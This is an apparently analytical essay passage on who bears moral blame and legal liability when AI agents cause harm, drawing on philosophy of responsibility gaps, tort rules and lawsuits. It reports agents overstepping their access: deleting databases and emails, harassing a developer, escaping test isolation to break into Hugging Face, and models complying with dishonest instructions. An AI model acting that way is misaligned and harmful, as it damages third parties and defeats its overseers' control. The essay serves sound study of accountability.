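Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, because easy, untraceable harassment is alarming whether or not a human directs it. He is right about the danger to future victims, but the answer matters a great deal for the operator's responsibility. An operator who saw the attack and approved it would have knowingly consented to a deliberate wrong, and would be about as responsible as someone who had written it. An operator who never looked would be responsible for running an unsupervised agent among strangers, which is a different kind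 of failing.

An operator can switch an agent off or take away its ability to publish. One comment from the agent's account was therefore plainly wrong to argue, in the operator's defence, that an operator cannot retrain or dismiss an agent as a boss can an employee, and can do little beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked the operator to switch the agent off, and the account then stopped posting.

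### The moral crumple zone

The opposite injustice is to blame an individual for the failure of a system that they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of the cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people still blamed the accident on human error.

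An approval prompt can mislead in a similar way, because it may show a command without showing what the command will do. Suppose a travel company tells a booking clerk to use an AI agent and answer its prompts, about two hundred a day. One prompt reads "Run cleanup.sh?", where cleanup.sh is a file containing a short program. The clerk clicks "allow", and the program erases several hundred customers' bookings. The company's log lists the clerk as having approved the command.

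The clerk did not understand what they were approving, because the file's name gave no hint that it would erase bookings. Refusing would have delayed the work the company had assigned, and there was little time to investigate. If only about one in seven professional testers refused a clearly dangerous command, it makes little sense to expect a booking clerk to catch one that looked like routine cleanup. The company could have prevented the loss far more easily, for instance by not letting the agent erase bookings. As the clerk's employer, it would probably have to compensate the customers anyway. But it might still dismiss the clerk and publicly blame human error, leaving the faulty arrangement in place for the next clerk.

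The obvious reply is that someone who switches off review has chosen to give up control. This is a good answer to MJ Rathbun's operator, who set up the experiment voluntarily, told the agent not to ask, and could have ended it at any time. The operator enjoyed an experiment that harmed Shambaugh. The reply also works for an engineer who uses an option with "dangerously" in its name to skip approval prompts on a machine that holds customers' data.

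This answer is much weaker when the choice was not really theirs. If the travel company's IT department had turned the prompts off before giving the clerk the agent, the clerk would not have made the choice at all. If the clerk turned them off because nobody could meet the company's targets with them on, most of the responsibility would still lie with whoever set the targets. Employers and developers can foresee this. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

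People can also give up review selectively. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he checks each comment himself. That seems about right, because Kai can reasonably accept some risk to his own work to save time, but his colleagues haven't agreed to take on risk for his convenience.

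Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode unless the user or their employer has chosen otherwise. Anthropic therefore chose auto mode for users who have never opened the settings. It can fairly argue from its study that the classifier protects most people better than their own responses to approval prompts did, but it also warns that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If the classifier there lets through a command that destroys patients' records, perhaps no employee will have clicked "allow", and Garner Health and Anthropic will have to explain why nobody was asked.

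## Moral blame for harm that nobody intended

If an agent in auto mode destroyed patients' records at Garner Health and no employee had clicked "allow", the patients might still feel that somebody deserved blame. But it seems unfair to blame people for something they couldn't have prevented. A court could order a company to compensate the patients without deciding whether anyone was to blame, since people can be liable without being at fault.

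### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had control, meaning they could have prevented the harm by acting differently. They must also have had knowledge, meaning they knew what they were doing and what might come of it, or should have found out. A driver who has a first, unexpected seizure and hits a cyclist fails the control condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle fails the knowledge condition.

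*AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (Giessler, 2026), a set of seminar slides, gives a longer list of four conditions for blame, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causation, knowledge, freedom and intention. But people blame drunk drivers who meant no harm, so intention isn't necessary for blame, though it can make someone more blameworthy.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

People usually apply these conditions to a machine by asking whether it worked as its maker said it would. In an example from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, a candle's owner is responsible if the candle burns normally and the owner burns the house down with it, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode and the owner had little control over it.

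Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that learn. One example is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer built the system properly but could not have predicted this delay, because the system has since changed its own settings. The delay isn't an ordinary defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that sometimes nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does, and calls this a responsibility gap.

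In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had a reason, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they could not foresee every choice it would make after learning from experience. Blaming the commanding officer seems unfair if the machine really chose the target. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

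Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. No human controlled the machine's harmful act or could have predicted it.
2. A person deserves blame for a harmful act only if they controlled it or could have predicted it.
3. The machine can't deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

The second premise requires either control or prediction, rather than both, as is usual. This makes the argument harder to reject, because someone who had neither would also fail a test that required both.

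Matthias attributes the responsibility gap mainly to unpredictability, while Sparrow thinks unpredictability alone is not enough to create one. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks the same may be true of an officer who uses a weapon whose only autonomy is that people can't always predict what it will do. In his view, there is a gap only when the machine makes its own decisions in some stronger sense. His argument therefore applies to AI agents only if they make decisions in that sense, which is disputed.

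Unlike Matthias's elevator, a language model normally stops learning before customers use it, so its developer can test the same model that customers will run. But the model's output depends on everything in its input, including files and notes from earlier sessions. The agent that attacked Shambaugh could rewrite the file describing its own personality. A developer who has tested a model on thousands of inputs may therefore still not know how it will respond to the next one.

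### The decision to grant access

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace an agent's deletion of a live system back to the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. They think the word "autonomous" hides these human choices. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant use it for a being that can reflect on moral principles and adopt them. An agent can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without taking over anyone's moral responsibility.

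A drunk driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but most people still blame the driver for choosing to drink and then drive. A deployer who gives an agent a key to a whole hosting account may also be to blame for that earlier choice, if they could have foreseen what the agent might do with the key.

Sparrow compares blaming the programmers of an autonomous machine to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. This is a poor comparison for most AI agents. Parents have to let their adult children run their own lives, but an agent remains in a company's care while it uses a key that the company can cancel at any time.

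However, blame depends on what people knew or should have known, as well as on what they controlled. PocketOS freely created its token and stored it in a file, but by Crane's account nobody there knew that the token could delete data. Tracing the deletion back to those decisions shows who could have prevented it. Whether they deserve blame also depends on whether they should have checked what the token could do.

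A retired teacher who could have refused to use an email agent may have had no way of knowing what was wrong with it. For this reason, Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts too much weight on control. Burgess argues that whoever receives something from another part of a system is free to refuse it, and is therefore responsible for accepting it. The agent software doesn't have to run the command a model produces, and nobody has to use the agent at all. On this view, the end user has "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". Burgess does allow that evidence of negligent policies elsewhere in the system might shift the balance of blame.

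### Blame for taking a risk

The second premise is doubtful if "predicted" means knowing that this particular harm would happen. Someone who fires a gun into the air in a crowded town can't tell where the bullet will land, and it will probably hit nobody. If it kills a passer-by, people will still blame the shooter, who knew enough about the danger that they should not have fired.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics don't usefully answer the question of responsibility, because even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a given elevator could still make a mistake. That seems wrong about blame. Such a figure can't identify the next error, but it helps people decide whether using the machine is a reasonable risk. In another footnote, Matthias concedes much of this point by allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper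 warnings.

Blame is harder to judge when someone never thought about the risk. On one view, people deserve blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance was their own fault, which requires that they knowingly skipped a check at some point. On another view, failing to notice an obvious danger to others can itself deserve blame, because it shows how little the person cared about them.

The two views can differ on whether to blame the landlord, who could have discovered in five minutes that the heating login also worked in the greenhouse. On the first view, the landlord deserves blame only for thinking of testing the login and not bothering. On the second, the landlord might deserve blame even without having thought of it, if a considerate person would have. A considerate person probably wouldn't have, given the manual's assurance that the login worked only for the apartment block.

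The second view is closer to how people judge each other in everyday life. A driver who never thinks about cyclists is no less to blame than one who thinks about them and takes a chance. But this view is hard to apply to AI agents, because dangers that are obvious to a software engineer may be unknown to most of the people who now use agents.

Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens argue against Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous military robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A company director could make the same promise about the company's AI agents. Victims would have someone to question, and the director would have a good reason to restrict what the agents could do.

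But someone can accept responsibility without deserving blame. If the director had taken every reasonable precaution, customers might fairly expect an apology or even a resignation, but they would have no reason to think the director had behaved badly. The promise also has to come from someone with real power over the agents. If a company made a booking clerk sign it, the clerk would become another moral crumple zone.

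### Whether the machine could deserve blame

Sparrow argues that a machine can be blamed only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering that people would take seriously. If the machine later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had wronged it and owed it something. Keeping a robot from playing chess online would not count as punishment. Sparrow adds that a robot that passed this test would be useless for its original purpose of sparing soldiers' lives, because its loss would matter as much as a soldier's death.

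Sparrow compares robots in this position to child soldiers, who can make decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Because their commanders don't fully control them, Sparrow thinks it is problematic to hold the commanders responsible for what the children do. But if the children killed civilians, most people would blame the commander who sent them into battle. One reason it was wrong to send them is that they can't answer for their actions. Likewise, an agent's inability to deserve blame could be a reason to expect more care from the person who gives it a dangerous credential.

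*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with fully autonomous weapons. One reason to doubt the argument is that it excuses the commander because the robot chose to kill, while denying that the robot can be responsible. It is unclear why the "choice" of something that can't be responsible should excuse anyone. Sparrow could reply that a child's choice can excuse others even when the child isn't responsible, so the disagreement comes back to whether the commander is really excused.

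People may blame a machine even if it doesn't deserve blame. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites growing evidence that people ascribe moral status to AI systems after interacting with them. It describes an "ethics sink", in which people mistakenly treat something as a moral agent and so fail to notice that nobody has taken responsibility. An agent's written apology could have this effect. After Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, it told her that she was right to be upset. A customer who received this kind of message might feel that the guilty party had accepted responsibility, and never ask who had connected the agent to the mailbox.

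### Blame among several people

Several people may each deserve some of the blame for a harm, even if nobody deserves all of it. Suppose an employee creates a token with too many permissions because the hosting company's instructions are unclear. A colleague saves the token in a file, assuming that it can only change web addresses. A third employee connects an agent to that file and others, assuming that none of them contain tokens. Each has made a small mistake, and together these mistakes allow the agent to delete the customer database.

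Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap comes down to questions about how groups act and to an older problem that philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which harm results from the combined decisions of people who each did a small part. Hospitals, armies and banks all cause harm in this way. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also states that the difficulty of distributing responsibility is not specific to AI. If the gap is the same problem, people can use familiar remedies, such as giving one employee the job of reviewing every access key an AI agent can use.

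A person's share of the blame doesn't shrink just because more people join in. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is fully to blame. The same can be true of carelessness. If two engineers each knew that the token was dangerous and each left it where the agent could find it, neither engineer's fault excuses the other.

The three employees are in a different position, because none of them knew enough to see the danger. Each may deserve only mild criticism, and their small faults together don't make any one of them seriously blameworthy. Their manager might deserve more criticism if the manager organised the work so that nobody was responsible for checking keys. If the manager also acted reasonably, it might still make sense to blame the company for its poor procedures. This is blame in a looser sense, since a company has no conscience, but the people who run it can admit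 the failure and change the procedures.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale University, describes AI in a way that could explain why blame is so difficult to assign in these cases. According to a lecture notice from Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he holds that AI systems solve problems and affect the world "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". On this view they are agents without minds, whereas people have long assumed that acting successfully requires intelligence. In *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026; Italian original 2025), Floridi expects that people will one day use the term "artificial intelligence" as they now use "horsepower", without taking it literally.

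On this account, an AI agent differs from both a simple tool and a person. Unlike a hammer, it can respond to a failed login by looking for a key. But if it has no understanding or intention, it can't meet the knowledge condition for blame, so blaming it makes no sense. Some researchers would dispute that advanced models lack all understanding, but the conclusion about blame requires only the weaker claim that current agents can't answer for their actions in the way a person can.

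The opening chapter of Floridi's book suggests that traditional models of responsibility may not be enough when an AI system's decisions are influenced by developers, data scientists, users, other AI systems and its own learning. People may need to distribute responsibility among everyone who designs, develops, deploys and operates the system. Floridi also expects that new ideas about strict liability may emerge.

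Giessler attributes the idea of "responsibility evaporation" to a 2025 article by Floridi. The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the system but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. Giessler writes that everyone is responsible, "just not enough". *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* cites 2025 work by Floridi for a more hopeful view, in which humans can and must take responsibility, since AI systems can't, and have the means to oversee those systems.

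The book's proposal to distribute responsibility fits the hopeful view better. Evaporation is a reasonable description of what can happen in practice, when each company blames the others and the victim gives up. As a claim about what people deserve, it assumes that blame is a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. A user who asked for something reasonable may deserve very little blame. But if a developer knew that its agent often used keys it wasn't supposed to use, and released it without a warning, the number of other people involved would be no excuse.

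### When nobody deserves blame

Sometimes harm occurs even though everyone has taken reasonable care. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay. In a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. The example involves no learning machine, so accidents without fault existed before AI.

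Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think that many are harmless. If an AI agent ruins a batch of bread even though its owner chose it carefully, tested it and limited its access, blaming the owner would achieve little. An insurer can pay for the bread, and the developer can investigate the fault. A gap may even be better than blaming a scapegoat.

Sparrow disagrees about war, arguing that enemies are owed at least that someone takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives should be able to learn who was responsible and why it happened. Sparrow thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes, even though accidents happen in war too. This argument depends on a special duty to people whom an army sets out to kill, so it does little to show that it is wrong for a company to use an agent to manage bookings.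 It applies more strongly to an agent that could shut down a hospital's equipment.

The harmless view also depends on how much care people took beforehand. Matthias thinks society accepts some risky machines because their benefits outweigh their dangers, but the people who benefit are not always the ones who are harmed. A company might save money by running agents without supervision and call each deletion an unforeseeable accident. After the third deletion, its customers could reasonably reply that the company knew the risk and chose to accept it. Philosophers still disagree about which gaps remain once such cases are set aside, and *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral gap has won enough support to settle the matter.

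### Two bakeries and one deletion

Imagine two bakeries that use the same agent to update the opening hours on their websites. Each owner gives the agent a key to the bakery's whole hosting account, although both know they could set up a narrower key in ten minutes. At one bakery, the agent deletes the order book, and several couples have no cake at their weddings. At the other, it updates the opening hours for years without trouble. The owners made the same choice with the same information, and the difference in outcome was luck.

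The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in the 1970s. People think blame should depend only on what someone could control, but they blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless one who gets home safely.

One response is that the two owners deserve equal blame, because both took an unreasonable risk with their customers' orders and neither controlled what the agent did next. People may react more strongly to the first owner because of the ruined weddings, or because the deletion makes the risk look greater than it seemed beforehand. On this view, those reactions are understandable but don't reflect what the owners deserve, which is the same degree of criticism, whether harsh or mild.

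The other response is that results matter, and only the first owner has ruined people's weddings. Sparrow's discussion of artillery suggests this view, since an officer who accepts the risk of a stray shell becomes responsible for the deaths if the shell kills someone. A compromise is that the owners were equally careless but the first is responsible for more. This seems the most convincing view, because it explains why the first owner should apologise to the couples without implying that the second is a more careful person.

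Someone who accepts the responsibility gap would say that neither owner is to blame for the deletion itself, because neither controlled or predicted it. Both can still be criticised for granting too much access, so the gap may give less reason to judge the owners differently than it first appears to. Sharing the blame with the developer or the hosting company doesn't give a reason either, because both bakeries used the same products. This gap also isn't one of the harmless ones, because both owners ignored an easy precaution.

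The owners can owe very different compensation even if they are equally to blame. The first may have to refund the couples, while the second has nobody to compensate. Requiring the refund doesn't imply that the first owner is worse. The couples have lost something, and it seems fairer for the careless owner to bear the cost than for them to.

Insurance can remove much of the luck from payment too. Suppose a hundred bakeries take the same risk, and on average one of them causes a $20,000 loss each year. Without insurance, that owner pays $20,000 and the other 99 pay nothing. If each owner pays $200 a year into a common fund, the fund covers the loss. An insurer could also charge less to owners who use the narrower key, so that the price depends on the risk they take and not on what happens to them.

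The second owner was already careless to leave the powerful key in place, but leaving it there after hearing about the first bakery's loss would be worse, because the danger would then be much harder to overlook.

### Cheating through a machine

All these cases rest on the assumption that the person behind the agent did not want the harm. But research that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 suggests that people sometimes use a machine to get a dishonest result without having to ask for it. The research comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

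In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some reported the number themselves. Others had a machine report it, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. One group wrote rules for which number to report for each roll. Another chose the machine's training data, which came from an honest player, a player who sometimes cheated or one who always reported a six. A third group set a goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

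| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | About half |
| Set a goal for the machine | 12–16% |

The people who set a goal for the machine never had to tell it to lie about the die roll. But they could easily have worked out that it could earn them extra money only by misreporting the roll. They controlled the setting and had reason to know what it would lead to, so the machine's part in the lie gives them little excuse.

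Comparing the first and last rows doesn't isolate the effect of using a machine, because the goal-setting group also had a vaguer way of cheating. The difference between writing rules and setting goals is more informative, since both groups used a machine, and it suggests that vagueness itself makes cheating easier. The amounts at stake were presumably small, and no identifiable person lost money, so the percentages may not apply when cheating could ruin a colleague or a customer.

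In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. There was only some evidence that they intended more cheating when they wrote for the model, but the recipients differed much more in how often they complied. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty in the die task, human helpers complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Newer models may behave differently, but the results show one way delegation can remove a safeguard, since a dishonest manager who needs an employee's help runs the risk that the employee will refuse.

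The experiment is a reason to look closely at vague requests from people who stood to gain. Andrew wanted a better place on the gym's waiting list, and an agent could get him one by removing somebody else. His request may have been innocent, but its vagueness is not evidence that it was. Crane, by contrast, had nothing to gain from losing his own database, so there is little reason to suspect that he welcomed the loss.

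The researchers also tried several ways of stopping the models from cheating. General encouragement to behave ethically often failed, and the most effective method was to explicitly forbid cheating on the task in the user's instructions. But the researchers thought such measures could not be scaled up or relied on to protect people. Someone who tells an agent to increase profits can also tell it not to lie to customers, and if they considered adding this but chose not to, they can hardly claim to be surprised by the lies.

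## Dividing liability among users, companies and developers

Two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, but a court has to divide the damages between them, because the victim would collect twice if each paid in full. After an accident with an AI agent, the damages may have to be divided among many parties. Axios lists the company that made the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the business that adapted and deployed the agent, and the user who set the task. Yao complains that public debate tends to consider only the person who gave the instruction and the company that built the system, although courts have long had rules for dividing a loss among several wrongdoers.

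### How a court divides $100,000

In a hypothetical case, a farmer uses an AI agent to water fields from a canal. A farm-services company runs the agent and has given it a login for the canal's control system. The agent opens a gate several miles from the farm, flooding a carpenter's workshop and ruining timber and machines worth $100,000. The carpenter sues everyone involved, and a jury finds all four defendants careless.

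| Party | What it did wrong | Share of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer (user) | Dismissed two flood alerts without reading them | 10% |
| Farm-services company (deployer) | Gave the agent the login without checking which gates it opened | 40% |
| Developer | Knew from tests that the agent often used controls outside its task, and told nobody | 30% |
| Canal company (owner of the insecure system) | Let any customer's login open any gate | 20% |

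Dividing liability in this way is called comparative fault. Jurors have no formula for the percentages, so they consider how careless each party was and how much that carelessness contributed to the harm. Another jury might well choose different numbers. Jurors can also assign part of the fault to the victim. If the carpenter had also ignored a flood warning and the jury put 10% of the fault on the carpenter, the award would fall to $90,000. In many US states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing, but California only reduces the award.

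In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned about two thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot, and one third to Tesla. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes this as the first time a US jury held a manufacturer liable for an Autopilot-related crash.

Suppose that the farm-services company is bankrupt and uninsured. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the carpenter collects $60,000 and cannot recover the other $40,000. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole sum until the carpenter has been paid in full. The carpenter would probably pursue the developer, which has the most money. The developer could then claim contribution, which means making the other wrongdoers repay their shares. It would get $10,000 from the farmer and $20,000 from the canal company, and would end up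 paying $70,000 although it bore only 30% of the fault. Some courts reduce this burden by dividing the unpaid $40,000 among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Farmer pays | Developer pays | Canal company pays | Carpenter's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $10,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
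| The same, with the missing share spread | $16,667 | $50,000 | $33,333 | $0 |

If the farm-services company could pay, all three rules would produce the same final bills. The choice between them mostly decides who bears the loss when a wrongdoer has no money. The best argument for joint and several liability is that the carpenter did nothing wrong and each defendant did. But the rule can be harsh on a wealthy defendant with a very small share of the fault, so many American states have restricted it. California keeps it for financial losses such as the carpenter's timber, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and distress.

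Joint and several liability might also change what developers do before an accident. A developer that may have to pay for its customers' faults has a reason to require those customers to carry insurance, or to forbid them to connect an agent to canal gates.

### Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

Another approach is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Unlike Learned Hand's test, which several parties can fail at once, this approach compares the parties with each other.

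In the canal case, the farm-services company could have asked for a login limited to the farmer's own gates, for perhaps $200 in staff time. The canal company could have restricted every customer's login for $6,000, and the developer could have retrained the agent for $500,000. The farm-services company therefore seems to have had the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

The answer changes if the developer has 100,000 customers with the same problem. Narrower logins would cost them $200 each, or $20 million in total, so a single round of retraining for $500,000 would be far cheaper if it worked. Retraining can't rule out a bad step, so it may be best to do both. The developer could also have warned its customers, at almost no cost, that narrower logins were worth the $200. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that the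 companies hosting and deploying their models may deserve to share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

Taken literally, the rule would leave the carpenter with nothing, because the party that could have prevented this accident most cheaply is bankrupt. The rule is more useful for helping legislators decide which kind of company should normally pay, and helping jurors decide each party's percentage of liability, than for picking a single defendant. It also works badly when whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply had no reason to know of the danger.

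### When the developer grants the access

These divisions assume that different parties built the agent, gave it access and set its task. In a developer's own tests, one company often does all three. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the barrier and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

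In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left some safeguards off to learn the most that the models could do. This is a respectable reason, because a company that tests only a restrained model may learn too late what the model can do without restraint. But removing the restraint from the model makes the barrier around it more important.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other in a shared system and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not understand the significance of the messages. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as something their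 employer knows, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had no warning, even if nobody there knew all the facts.

OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. Much of the effort was pointless, since the agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop looks like an easy precaution now, though it may have seemed less important in June.

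OpenAI could still try to share the liability. The agents exploited flaws in another company's software and in Hugging Face's own systems, and they used credentials that some account holders had left exposed on the internet. The account holders were arguably careless, and a jury might assign them a few percent of the fault. It is harder to fault a company for a flaw that nobody had discovered. OpenAI could not blame a customer for misusing the model or a deployer for giving it too much access, because it had filled both roles itself.

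Anthropic's disclosures show how two causes of an incident can both be traced to one company. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported that Anthropic's Claude models had breached the systems of three companies since April, and by September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been taking cybersecurity tests whose instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models' behavior, concluding that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

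If a human tester had been misled in this way, a court might excuse the tester and blame whoever set up the test. A model can't bear fault, so its recklessness counts against the company that trained it, if that company was careless in training or testing it. If Anthropic was responsible for both the connection and the model, it makes little difference to an injured company whether the fault was 80% for the connection and 20% for the model or the reverse.

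The division matters much more when a contractor sets up the test. Meta told Independent Tribune that Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for it, had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then hacked another company. Irregular did not respond to the paper's request for comment. If Meta's account is right, Meta could argue that the model would have harmed nobody on a properly isolated machine. Irregular could reply that a better model would not have hacked anyone, even with internet access. Both arguments could be correct, and a jury can accept both under comparative fault.

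### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and later admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

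OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that since July the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other companies is a fair complaint about enforcement, but it would be a weak defence to negligence, because American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for not equipping them with working radios, although most tug owners did not provide them either.

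But Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not for negligence. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community shares. He is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. Even then, the court orders would probably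 matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI has acknowledged many of the facts, including the reduced safeguards and the signs in May. The harder questions are whether its promises about safety misled anyone and whether risky research on a company's own computers can be a public nuisance. A break-in at one company doesn't obviously interfere with a right that everyone shares. Bonta argues that the testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from it. This is close to Calabresi's argument, since it would be very expensive for millions of organisations to prepare for an attack that OpenAI could have contained in one place.

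Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an earlier suit in which a nonprofit law organisation seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the same attack. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks court orders against all five and cites incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these suits succeed, they could make testing safer without compensating the companies that the agents broke into.

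### What contracts can move

Businesses can use contracts to change who finally pays. Software terms often include an indemnity (a promise to reimburse the other side if an outsider sues it) and a cap on what the seller owes, like the one in Taskade's terms.

Suppose the developer in the canal case had sold its agent to the farm-services company under a contract that capped the developer's liability to that company at one year's fees, or $3,000. Suppose also that the farm-services company is solvent and has paid the carpenter the full $100,000. It can recover $10,000 from the farmer and $20,000 from the canal company. Without the cap, it could also claim $30,000 from the developer. If the cap applies to that claim, the farm-services company gets only $3,000 from the developer and bears $67,000 itself, although the jury assigned it only 40% of the fault.

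The cap has no effect on the carpenter, who never agreed to it and can still sue the developer. An indemnity also leaves the carpenter free to sue, and only entitles the developer to ask the farm-services company for its money back. That promise is worth very little if the company is bankrupt. An expert quoted by Independent Tribune compares these disputes to one in which a homeowner sues a shop over a faulty product and the shop then sues the manufacturer.

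It often makes sense to shift losses by contract. A developer can't inspect every canal its customers connect an agent to, and a customer may accept more risk for a lower price. But the two sides bargain over their own losses and may give little thought to strangers. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) build an economic model of a user, an agent's provider and the platform on which the agent acts. They find that the provider spends too little on safety when the platform or other people bear part of the harm. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and their simulations are only illustrative, but it describes the carpenter's position well. If victims can sue the developer directly, it has to consider losses that its contract with the customer would otherwise let it ignore.

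### The EU's new product liability rules

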